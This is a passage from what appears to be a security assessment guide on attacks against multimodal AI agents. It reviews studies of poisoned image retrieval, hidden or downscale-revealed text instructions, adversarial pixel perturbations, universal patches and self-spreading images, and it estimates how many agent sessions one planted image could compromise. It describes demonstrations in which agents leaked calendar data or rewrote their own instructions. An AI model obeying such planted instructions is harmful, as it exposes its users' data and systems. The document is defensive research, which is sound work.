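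The abstract's figure of up to 91% comes from the fourth model, SigLIP, which had found the genuine image for only 15% of questions before the attack. When a search rarely finds the right image, a planted entry has little competition. The success rate may also overstate the attack's success, because Edemacu and Shokri count any answer that appears in the false caption. In several configurations this rate is higher than the rate at which the search returned that caption, so some matches may be accidental. Even so, an assessor checking who can add pictures to a collection should also check who can edit their captions and tags.

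In all of these attacks, the attacker knows what the user will ask, but does not need the exact words. When Edemacu and Shokri reworded the questions, success rates changed by a few percentage points. When Liu and colleagues reworded theirs and kept the same photo, the simple attack's success rate fell from 98% to 95%. Predicting the topic seems to be enough, and that isn't hard for an internal help system or a product catalogue.

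### One image for many questions

Shereen and colleagues studied two collections of document pages stored as images, one with 1,000 pages and one with 1,538. The attacker planted a single page and, in the main version, had full access to both the embedding model and the VLM. The planted page looked almost the same as an ordinary one but carried an adversarial perturbation (small computed pixel changes). The table gives results for the smaller collection and three embedding models. The last three columns show how often the planted page ranked first, with ranges across three VLMs.

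| Embedding model | Relevant page came first before the attack | One targeted question | Five related questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 21% | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 58% | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |

The figures for one question come from only five planted pages each, so the difference between 60% and 80% is a single page. It is clearer that with ColPali and GME, which are newer and built for this kind of search, the planted page did worse as the attacker tried to cover more questions. It never came first for questions in general, but it reached the top five for about 5% of them with ColPali and 13% to 19% with GME.

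CLIP-L behaves differently because it places texts in one region of the space and images in another, an effect known as the modality gap. Suppose all queries lie between 0 and 20 degrees and all genuine images between 60 and 80. A planted image at 10 degrees is then closer to every query than any genuine image is, even though it is unrelated to all of the queries. ColPali and GME show little of this gap. Their genuine pages lie among the queries, as in the first example, so one planted page can't be the closest to every query.

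CLIP-L was also the worst of the three at finding relevant pages, ranking one first for only 21% of questions. Someone building a document search today would have good reason to choose another model anyway. But CLIP-L remains popular, with 7.2 million downloads in one month in late 2025, according to Shereen and colleagues.

With the newer embedding models, the search stopped the universal attack. When Shereen and colleagues bypassed the search and gave the universal page to the VLM, most combinations of models produced the attacker's chosen sentence, a refusal to reply, almost word for word. A test of the VLM alone would have made the system look far more vulnerable to this attack than it was.

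The global attack in *MM-POISONRAG* also aims at every question. With access to the embedding model alone, Ha and colleagues planted five images that pushed nearly all the genuine ones out of the search results. The search still found the right image for 1.6% of MultimodalQA questions and for none of the WebQA questions. With access to the reranker and the VLM as well, they brought the accuracy of answers on WebQA below 1% with a single image. But these results all come from a version of CLIP, and they tested the images on the same questions they had used to compute them. Shereen and colleagues kept back a fifth of their questions for testing the universal attack, which gives a better idea of how it would do on questions the attacker has never seen.

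### Attackers who don't know the models

In Shereen and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed for one set of models did not work on others. When the attacker knew neither the embedding model nor the VLM, the search never returned the planted page in its top five results, even for a single targeted question. Computing the perturbation against several models at once helped only if the target's own models were among them. When the attacker knew only the embedding model, the planted page ranked first in 76% of runs with one targeted question, but it didn't change the answer.

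Pages whose visible content matches the question transferred better. Shereen and colleagues asked two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate a page for one targeted question without knowledge of the target system. Gemini's pages ranked first in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the embedding model, and GPT-5's in 20% to 40%. But GPT-5's pages did more to change the answer. On a scale where 1 means the system gave the attacker's answer word for word, they averaged between 0.63 and 0.88, while Gemini's averaged between 0.40 and 0.55. Pages computed for the wrong models, which had no visible effect, averaged about 0.46, so Gemini's pages seem to have done little once the VLM received them, even though the search found them more easily. For questions in general, neither model's pages ever reached the top five.

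In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha and colleagues computed images for CLIP and tested them against systems that used OpenCLIP or SigLIP. The local images remained effective, but the global images transferred only weakly. A local image shows something related to the question, so any good embedding model will place it near that question. A global image has no such connection and depends on peculiarities of one model that others may not share.

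Keeping the embedding model secret helps against universal images and other computed perturbations, but it does little against a picture that really does look relevant. An operator who uses a freely downloadable embedding model should assume that the attacker can identify it, or at least try the popular ones.

### What false answers leave unproven

The table below lists what the attacker knew and what the attack achieved in five of these studies. None of the five measured an unauthorised action.

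| Attack | What the attacker knew | Collection | Planted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The query; in one version also the embedding model | 481,782 and 335,135 pairs | Five pairs per query | False answer |
| Liang and colleagues | The query | 1,000 to 30,000 photos | One image per query | False answer |
| Ha and colleagues, local | The query; in one version also the embedding model | Probably hundreds to a few thousand entries | One pair per query | False answer |
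| Ha and colleagues, global | All the queries, and the embedding model or every model | Same as the local attack | Five entries or one | Wrong answers or a stock apology |
| Edemacu and Shokri | The query | Drawn from the same benchmarks | One caption per query | False answer |
| Shereen and colleagues, targeted | The query and, in the main version, both models | 1,000 and 1,538 pages | One page | False answer |
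| Shereen and colleagues, universal | Similar queries and, in the main version, both models | Same as the targeted attack | One page | Refusal to answer |

A model that gives a false answer is usually still doing what the user asked, but using evidence that is wrong. To take an unauthorised action, it has to treat something in the picture as an instruction, depart from the user's task and produce a tool call that the harness allows. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved content might prevent such actions but leave it just as likely to be misled by a doctored photograph. The generation rates in these studies therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to follow a planted instruction.

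The refusals come somewhat closer, because the model ignores the user's question and produces a sentence the attacker chose. But Shereen and colleagues got this result with full access to VLMs of under 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind commercial agents. A fixed sentence is also simpler than a valid tool call with the right inputs.

The retrieval rates carry over better, since an image's ranking doesn't depend on what the VLM does with it later. But adding an instruction may change the image's embedding or caption enough that the rates no longer apply. Liu and colleagues also planted ordinary prompt injections, some as text and some as perturbations of the image. The search never returned them, presumably because they didn't resemble anything users asked. An attacker would have to combine the instruction with content that ranks well. In a system that searches by caption,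 the captioning model might also write the instruction out, where a text filter could catch it. Liang and colleagues found that their text checks blocked every sample of PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that relies on written instructions, but only 23% of their own edited pictures.

A false answer can still lead to a harmful action when an agent acts on what it finds. Suppose a developer asks an agent to install whichever package the project's architecture diagram specifies, and the search returns a doctored diagram that names the attacker's package. The agent installs it with the developer's authorisation, without obeying any injected instruction. The false-answer rates are more directly relevant to agents like this, although the studies measured them on benchmark questions rather than tasks of this kind.

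## Judging whether the model would follow an instruction in an image

After an agent fetches a planted image, the instruction must survive image processing and the model must follow it. The likelihood of this depends largely on how the pixels carry the instruction. Researchers have demonstrated three methods: text that people overlook, text that appears only after the system shrinks the image, and computed pixel changes that contain no readable text. These methods require different things from the attacker and have not worked equally well against commercial models.

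### Text that people overlook

An attacker can write an instruction in a colour that nearly matches the background. A person sees a plain surface, but the image encoder can still pick up the small, regular differences that form the letters. Riley Goodside's off-white text from 2023 worked this way, as does the near-invisible version of InkJect. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, because the method relies only on the model's ability to read.

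A model that can read an instruction won't necessarily follow it. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tried two plainly visible instructions on a photo of a tiger and asked several VLMs what the photo showed. Every model could repeat the text when asked, but the open models with up to 32 billion parameters still described the tiger. Only larger models, including GPT-4 and a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, followed even the simpler instruction. This was an informal test on one photo, but it suggests that a small model may resist an injection only because it is bad at following instructions.

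Zhu then tested faint text on the 72-billion-parameter model, using 500 photos of cats and dogs. The text was an instruction to name a particular wrong breed. Colour values in an image usually run from 0 to 255. When Zhu changed them by at most 8, the model named that breed for up to 38% of the photos. With changes of up to 32, it did so for 77%.

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off between stealth and success on GPT-4-turbo, an old commercial model. With bright, easily visible text, their twelve wordings made the model output a fixed, harmless string between 73% and 100% of the time. When they blended the letters into the picture pixel by pixel, the rate never exceeded 10%. Their best compromise reached 64%. A shorter text in the same colour and position reached only 41%, so the wording mattered too.

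The 64% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would follow instructions in planted images. Nagaraja and colleagues sent each image without a user request, so the model had no other task. They also asked the model to output a fixed string rather than take an action, and they report no test of whether people noticed the text.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026), from Meta and UC Berkeley, tested more recent models and gave them a competing task. When the text in an image was at full contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made the attacker's tool call in 47% of tests. At the lowest contrast, neither ever did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 85% to 77%. Shrinking the text to 8 pixels high had a similar effect, with rates of 7% for Opus 4.7, 5% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Gemini.

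For some current models, then, an instruction may work only if anyone who opens the picture can see it. This helps users who look at an image before uploading it, but it helps less with autonomous retrieval, where the text only has to go unnoticed by whoever reviews the file before the agent fetches it. DeepKeep's claim about near-invisible text concerned other models, so this doesn't rule it out.

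### Text that appears when the system shrinks the image

When a system shrinks a large image, it computes each pixel of the small version from a group of pixels in the original, and some of those pixels can affect the result more than others. The simplest method, when shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height, keeps one pixel in every 16. The model receives only the kept pixels, while a person looking at the full-size image mostly sees the discarded ones. An attacker who knows which pixels most affect the result can alter them so that text appears only in the small version.

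*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that instructions hidden in an image until it is shrunk worked on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, its web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool an image that looked harmless. When the image was shrunk, text appeared that led the agent to send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address.

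The calendar theft also depended on the agent's permissions. The agent had access to Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the default configuration approved every tool call automatically. The user had uploaded the image, so the demonstration didn't test whether an agent would fetch one. The demonstration is evidence that the method works on real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is.

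The attacker also has to fit the image to the target, because products can use different shrinking methods and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits identified each product's method by sending test patterns and examining the results. An instruction hidden in an image made for one product may not appear on another, so the attack is probably better suited to one popular harness than to a mixture of them. The company has released a tool that generates such images, so an attacker no longer has to work out the mathematics. Its later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to other processing steps, such as dithering.

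An assessor should check whether reviewers see the same version of an image as the model. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size image, while the model received a smaller version. Claude Code and Codex also resize images. Trail of Bits doesn't list either among the products where image-scaling attacks worked, but a person who approves only the original file could miss text that appears only after resizing.

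### Perturbations with no readable text

An adversarial perturbation doesn't need letters. The attacker starts with an ordinary image x, picks a target output y, and searches for a change δ that makes the model as likely as possible to produce it:

maximise the average of log P(y | x + δ, c) over requests c, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

P is the probability that the model outputs y when given the changed image and the user's request c. No colour value may change by more than ε, and a small ε keeps the image looking normal. Averaging over many requests helps the image work for users whose exact words the attacker doesn't know.

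To run this search, the attacker calculates how a tiny change to each colour value would affect the probability, adjusts all the values slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats. The calculation runs backwards through the whole model, so it needs the model's weights. A commercial API returns text without exposing the weights, so attackers usually compute the perturbation on similar open models and hope it transfers to the target.

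The method can be very effective when the attacker has the model's weights. In *Image Hijacks* (2024), Bailey, Ong and colleagues attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and tested their images on 1,000 requests not used in the search. The model replied with the attacker's exact sentence at least 94% of the time when the limit on changes to colour values was 4 or more, but never when the limit was 2.

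Zhang and colleagues made self-interpreting images, which steer a model's answer without dictating its words. These images worked on three open models that could not recognise even black text on a white background. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that reads text poorly is safe from image perturbations.

Transfer to other models has been much less successful. Bailey and colleagues found that images computed for LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and images computed for BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. An image computed for two models worked on one 99.8% of the time and on the other 80.6% of the time, but it never worked on a third.

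Zhang and colleagues had some success transferring their images between open models, but almost none on GPT-4o. Images meant to make GPT-4o's answers positive lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%, and images meant to make them negative raised the share of negative answers from 5% to 6%. Images meant to make them neutral raised the share of neutral answers from 67% to 83%, but this is weak evidence of control because GPT-4o's answers were already neutral most of the time.

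Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and stricter goals. They tried to make six VLMs, three commercial and three open, reveal private data or make a particular tool call. Two transfer methods failed every time, and a third succeeded in at most 10% of tests on any model. The researchers suggest that perturbations transfer more easily between older image classifiers because classifiers have far fewer possible outputs. A classifier with K labels has K possible outputs, whereas a VLM with a vocabulary of N tokens has N to the power L possible outputs of length L. A perturbation that is only roughly right may be enough to change a label, but it is unlikely to produce one exact string.

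This only protects models whose weights are private. An attacker who knows that an agent runs on an open model can download the model and compute a perturbation directly. Current evidence suggests that written instructions are the more pressing concern for an agent that runs on a closed commercial model.

### Why an exact tool call is hard to induce

An attacker who only wants the model to describe an image wrongly can succeed with many different sentences, but a tool call must have the right function name and inputs, in the format that the harness recognises. A single misspelled input can make the call fail, and no call is made if the model only says it will call the tool.

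A model produces its output one token at a time, so the probability of an exact output is a product:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂, given y₁) × … × P(y_L, given all earlier tokens)

Suppose a tool call has 40 tokens and the image makes each correct token 98% likely, given the ones before it. The model then produces the whole call correctly about 45% of the time. If each token is 95% likely, this falls to about 13%.

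Zhu's results show that causing an error is easier than controlling which error the model makes. Without an attack, the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA named the wrong breed for 9% of the photos. One transferred perturbation raised this to 46%, but the model named the attacker's chosen breed for only 9%. The model chose from just four breeds, so even getting it to name a particular one was far easier than getting it to make a tool call.

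Bailey and colleagues found a similar gap with full access to the model's weights. In one test, they could change only a fixed square covering 7% of the image. The model produced the attacker's sentence 95% of the time, but produced a working email command, which had to include the user's own message, only 4% of the time. When they could change the whole image by up to 32 per colour value, the email command succeeded 96% of the time, so an attacker with enough control over the image can overcome the difficulty.

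Chen and colleagues made the task easier by putting the desired output in the image, so the model only has to copy it. Earlier injections described what the attacker wanted done and left the model to work out the right call. With the new images, the model can also go on to answer the user's question, so the two tasks compete less. Across the six models, the change raised the average success rate on the first try from 8.7% to 31.7%.

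### Results on recent commercial models

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the attacker controlled only the image. The user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the system prompt told the model to call the available tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The experiments used 100 document questions, each paired with a different target call. An attack succeeded only if the model made that call with exactly the attacker's inputs. In a second set of tests, the attacker tried to extract private details that the system prompt told the model not to reveal.

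After the first attempt, an automated attacker could revise the text based on the target model's replies. It had up to 1,600 attempts, in 50 rounds of 32.

| Model | Tool call, task described in the image | Tool call, output supplied, first try | Tool call, up to 1,600 attempts | Private data, up to 1,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
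| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |

An assessor who tried one obvious instruction on Opus 4.7 would probably see it fail and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The search matters most for the two more resistant models. Successful attacks on Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds, or over 500 attempts, while half of the successful attacks on Gemini took only one round.

An attacker can refine the image's text using their own account with the same provider, then plant only the version that works. The victim's agent then receives a single image, so a limit on repeated attempts in the victim's system would not help. However, the attacker can't privately test the image against the victim's exact request.

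Chen and colleagues estimated how much this matters by moving each optimised text to another image with another user request. The text still produced the tool call in 30% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. When the attacker knew the request but optimised the text on Opus 4.7, the rates were 20% and 39%. Chen and colleagues don't report a test in which the attacker knew neither the request nor the model. For a planted image, 30% and 56% are better starting estimates than 47% and 85%, if the attacker can guess which model the agent uses.

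Even these rates may not apply to images that an agent fetches. When testing the commercial models, Chen and colleagues put each image in the user's message, and they did not test images returned by a tool. They expect the attack to work less well through a tool, because developers train models to give tool results less weight than the user's words. An assessor therefore has to find out how the harness passes a fetched image to the model. If it inserts the image in a user message, the published rates are more directly relevant.

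A warning in the system prompt helped some models more than others. When Chen and colleagues told the models to treat text in images as data, the tool-call rate fell to 11% for Opus 4.7 and 14% for Gemini, but only to 36% for GPT-5.5. They had optimised the images against models without the warning, so an attacker who optimised against models with it would probably succeed more often.

### Images that strengthen an injection in text

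An attacker can also use an image and text together. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called CrossInject. It perturbs the image, puts an instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads, and appends computed text to the user's command. It got two purpose-built agents, a recipe assistant and a poetry assistant, to do an unrelated text-processing task in 8% to 97% of tests.

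The image contributed to the attack's success, but it wasn't enough alone. When Wang and colleagues left out the perturbation in their sentiment-analysis tests, the success rate fell by about 18 percentage points on average. An earlier attack that used only a perturbed image never succeeded. These experiments used two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision, and let the attacker alter the user's own command, which someone who only plants an image can't do.

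Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a more realistic agent. They simulated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in a channel on the chat platform Discord, where strangers could send it messages and images. The attacker needed OpenClaw to overwrite one of the files it loads into its system prompt at every launch, without posting any other reply that might alert someone. OpenClaw's prompts warned the model against following instructions in outside content.

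With text alone, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after a long automated search. With a fixed text message and an optimised image, it worked in 90% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini. The agent changed its own instructions, and a later message got it to download and run a script.

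This shows that an image can make a weak injection effective. But the paper reports no OpenClaw test with the image alone, so it is unclear how much the image would have done without the message. An attacker who plants an image in a repository could often supply text too, for instance in a README that refers to the image. Testing the text and the image separately could miss their combined effect.

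### Whether models obey in an image what they refuse in text

The OpenClaw results do not establish whether models obey instructions in images that they would refuse in text, because the experiment changed both the content and the form of the messages. The attacker optimised one set of messages for text alone, then combined a different, fixed message with an optimised image. Testing the difference would require keeping the instruction the same and changing only its form.

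Zhang and colleagues did compare equivalent instructions. They gave three open models twelve instructions, such as answering in French or adding a promotional message, first as ordinary text in the user's prompt and then as a perturbation. The perturbation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 36 comparisons, sometimes by only a percentage point, and text had the higher rate in nine. The largest differences included these:

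| Instruction | Model | As text | As a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a promotional message | InstructBLIP | 1% | 49% |
| Answer in French | InstructBLIP | 5% | 36% |
| Answer informally | LLaVA | 2% | 36% |
| Answer informally | MiniGPT-4 | 60% | 18% |
| Answer positively | LLaVA | 68% | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on image descriptions had weakened these models' ability to follow other instructions. The models were not refusing the text on safety grounds, since answering in French is harmless. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers optimised each perturbation over thousands of steps but used the text as written.

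Bailey and colleagues found the opposite with a false claim about the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they put the claim in the text prompt, LLaVA answered all 20 test questions as though it were true. When they instead perturbed an image to imitate that prompt, LLaVA did so for 85% of the questions with no limit on the changes to the image, and for 40% when each colour value could change by at most 32. A weaker effect from the image is to be expected, since their method designs it to imitate the text.

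Wang and colleagues also tested similar instructions as plain text in a document or web page and as a perturbation in an image. The plain text got the agents to carry out an unrelated task in 5% to 76% of tests, depending on the agent, model and task. The image attack never succeeded.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that images get past refusals. All three comparisons used open models and perturbations, whereas the most successful attacks on commercial models use readable text in the image. To test the claim for a particular agent, an assessor would have to give it the same wording as plain text and as readable text in an image, through the same route and with the same user request.

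### Developers' published resistance figures

Developers report attack success rates for their own models, usually in the model's system card. The figures below are for Anthropic's models. Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 results, VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 from the system card, and the comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

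| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

| Model | Attempts allowed | Success in a test by the security firm Gray Swan |
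|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

For browser agents, The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement on the browser results for Opus 4.5, if the tests were equally difficult. To compare the two properly, an assessor would need to know how many attempts the attacker had in each scenario and how much effort went into them.

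None of these numbers should be read as the chance that a model follows an instruction in an image. The Decoder's example of prompt injection is hidden text on a web page, and it is unclear how many of the attacks, if any, appeared only in pixels. Agents that operate a computer usually work from screenshots, so some instructions in the Opus 4.6 test probably did reach the model that way. The high rate is a reason for caution, but the coding and computer tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to images.

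How a developer counts successes also matters, because the same overall rate can mean very different risks for someone who runs one particular agent. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, the attacker would get through at least once in about 76% of environments. If the successes were concentrated in a few weak environments, the attacker could get through in as few as 1.4% of environments.

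Other developers had published less by June 2026. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Readers therefore have little from either developer to compare with the rates that Chen and colleagues measured on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

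For Anthropic's models, the closest comparison is between Opus 4.7, which made the attacker's tool call in 47% of Chen and colleagues' image tests, and Opus 4.8, whose rate in Gray Swan's test was 5.5%. Chen and colleagues allowed over a hundred times as many attempts, and their attacker tuned each image to the user's request, so the gap doesn't show that images are more dangerous than text or that the newer model fixed the problem.

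Results for Opus 5 or GPT-5.5 may also not carry over to newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An assessor reading the newer models' system cards should look for tests in which the instruction existed only as pixels and the image arrived as a tool result. A low attack success rate on any other test doesn't show how the model would treat an image it fetched itself.

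## Estimating how many users one planted image can reach

Each victim's own agent fetches the planted image and acts on it with the permissions the victim has given it, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anyone's session. If the image carries an instruction to add a login system, the agent writes that code into the victim's project from the victim's account. The attacker makes, tests and places the image once, and reaching more victims takes no further work or money. The number of victims depends on how many sessions come across the image and how often each step of the attack works.

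### The estimate

A rough estimate multiplies the number of sessions by four shares:

affected sessions = sessions on the route × share that fetch the image × share in which the payload stays readable × share that obey × share with permission to act

"Sessions on the route" means the sessions over a stated period in which an agent works with the repository, website or collection that holds the image. The four shares are the conditional probabilities from the earlier formula for harm, from "fetched" to "permitted". The estimate doesn't account for detection, so it includes unauthorised actions that a reviewer may catch before they do damage.

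Suppose agents work with a popular repository in 100,000 sessions. They fetch the image in 2% of these, the payload stays readable in 90% of those, and half of the agents that obey have the permission they need. With these assumed values, the attack would affect 900 sessions if every model obeyed. For the share that obey, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, provide a range from a public red-teaming competition, where 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro:

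- At 0.5%, the attack affects 900 × 0.005 = 4.5 sessions.
- At 8.5%, it affects 900 × 0.085 = 76.5 sessions.

An operator can replace some of the assumed values with measurements. For example, logs of tool calls show how often agents open image files. The share of sessions with the necessary permission is better measured among those that fetch images, because it may differ from the average over all sessions. An agent that opens a project's pictures is often building a web page, which requires permission to write code. If 90% of the sessions that fetch images have the necessary permission, the higher estimate rises from 76.5 to about 138.

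The number of affected users can be lower than the number of affected sessions. Suppose the 100,000 sessions belong to 5,000 developers with 20 sessions each. If the fetches are spread randomly across the sessions, the 76.5 affected sessions belong to about 76 people. But if the same 100 developers fetch the image in all 20 of their sessions, and the other steps vary independently, the attack affects about 54 people, some of them more than once.

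### Why an average success rate misleads

The competition's rates are the number of successful attacks divided by the number of all attempts, including first drafts and ideas that never worked. An attacker who tests images first, as described earlier, has no reason to plant these early or failed attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran some of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had broken a model worked on it again. At a 50% success rate, the estimate is 450 affected sessions, a hundred times the estimate based on the average for Opus 4.5. This may be too high for a planted image, because each rerun repeated the original task and conversation, whereas a model that fetches a planted image is handling a request that the attacker hasn't seen.

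Chen and colleagues' test, described earlier, is a closer match. They moved optimised text to a different image with a different user request. The table applies all of these rates to the same 900 sessions.

| Share that obey | Where the rate comes from | Affected sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8.5% | All attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5 |
| 30% | Optimised text moved to a new request, GPT-5.5 | 270 |
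| 50% | Successful attacks repeated on the same Claude or GPT model | 450 |
| 56% | Optimised text moved to a new request, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 504 |

The rates of 30% and 56% are probably still too high for autonomous retrieval, because they don't come from images that a tool returned. The competition's averages are limited in a different way, because most of its attacks reached the model as text. In its computer-use scenarios, where agents work from screenshots, the rate was 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, the image would affect about 10 sessions with Opus 4.5 and 146 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

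An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. For users of the same model and harness, the image is shrunk the same way and placed after the same system prompt. Their sessions differ mainly in the user's request and the randomness of the model's output, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on them together.

Suppose an attacker has made many candidate images, of which 1% work in half of the sessions where they could and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.5 in the competition. If the attacker plants a candidate at random, there is a 99% chance that it affects no sessions and a 1% chance that it affects about 450. The mean is 4.5 sessions, but the actual number is almost never close to that. If the attacker tests 300 candidates first, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and they can then expect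 to affect about 450 sessions.

If a company's developers all use one agent in one configuration, most planted images will have no effect on the company, but one that works on a single developer's agent will probably work on many of the others. This makes it unreliable to estimate the company's risk by treating sessions as independent. Under that assumption, if each session had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, 900 sessions would almost always produce fewer than a dozen successful attacks.

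### One image across many requests and screens

An image can reach many users only if it works without being adjusted to each of them. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that operate a Windows computer through screenshots. They made small pixel changes to a region covering about a seventh of the screen, which they called a Malicious Image Patch. The patch was part of either the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. It was meant to make the agent output a short program that filled the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the attacker's program exactly.

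Patches computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. They worked between 31% and 100% of the time with new requests on the same screenshot, but never on new screenshots. Aichberger and colleagues then computed universal patches using 12 requests and 12 screenshots, and tested them on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. The table gives the ranges across their tests. With fixed output, the model always picks the most likely next token. With sampled output, it picks the next token at random, weighted by probability.

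| Test of a universal patch | Success, fixed output | Success, sampled output |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same, with a different program labelling the items on the screen | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screenshots, after the agent had already taken several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| New requests and screenshots, on two other models that the patch was computed for | 100% | 93–96% |

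The patch in the last row was computed for three models in the Llama 3.2 family at once. It worked on the instruction-tuned version of the 90-billion-parameter model but failed on a fourth model, the base version. An image of this kind may therefore fail even on a model closely related to the ones it was computed for.

These rates measure how often agents obeyed the patch, and they are weak evidence of how often an agent would fetch one. Aichberger and colleagues kept desktop icons off the patch and put the malicious post first in the feed. In the test with several earlier steps, they added the patch to the screenshot once the agent had reached the website. They also had full access to the models' weights.

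Aichberger and colleagues argue that if these agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is right if that rate includes the chance that a user's agent comes across the image. In the worked example, only 2% of sessions using the right repository fetch the image.

In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of universal attack, in which one border could go around many pictures and make the model's output depend on what each picture showed. A driving system might then receive one false command at a junction and another at a roundabout. When each category of picture had its own target output, Qwen2.5-VL gave the attacker's chosen output for 93% of the test images with two categories, 66% with five and 31% with nine.

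The main tests put the border on many images and always used the same request, to describe the image. A planted image stays the same while users' requests vary, so the 66% does not estimate the share of users it would affect. The result is more relevant to an attacker who wants to plant pictures on several routes, since one border could work for all of them. The results also suggest that a small perturbation can produce only a limited number of behaviours. When Li and colleagues used eight categories and changed only the corners, which contain less than a quarter as many pixels as the border, the attack failed completely on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. All of these tests required the models' weights.

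Some harmful results need no permission. In *Phi*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed borders and patches that bias a model's opinion of a picture, even if the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. In their example, a landscape photo makes the model advise against visiting the place. Any agent that can answer a question can give biased advice, so the last share in the estimate becomes 100%. With the other values unchanged, an obedience rate of 8.5% gives 153 affected sessions instead of 76.5.

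Written instructions can also cover many situations. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks by one participant that together covered 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and nine models. But the participant could change a few words to suit each scenario, while a planted image's wording is fixed, so its instruction has to make sense in every session it reaches. An instruction to add something to the project's code fits far more sessions than one that names a particular file or email.

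### Broadcast and spread

The estimate so far describes a broadcast, in which the image stays where the attacker put it and agents fetch it from there, so the number of affected sessions is proportional to the number of sessions on the route. The image can also spread if agents that receive it pass it on to other agents. Growth can then be exponential and no longer depends on traffic to the original location.

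*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of spread. Each agent keeps its own album of recent images, normally ten, and a short history of its chats, with no memory shared between agents. In every round, the simulation pairs the agents at random. One agent in each pair searches its album for an image and sends it to the other with a question. The second agent answers and adds the image to its own album, which drops its oldest image when full.

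The attacker's image has to do two things. The search must choose it whatever the agent is planning to ask about, which is the universal retrieval discussed earlier, though here it competes with only nine other images. It must also make both agents produce the attacker's text. The growth of the attack then depends on three quantities:

- c is the share of agents that carry the image.
- β is the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question of an agent that doesn't have it.
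- γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round.

Gu and colleagues describe the change in c as

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is the gain from new carriers. It contains a factor of one half because only half of the agents receive an image in each round. The second term is the loss from agents whose albums have dropped the image. When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, so the image spreads if β/2 is larger than γ, or

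β > 2γ

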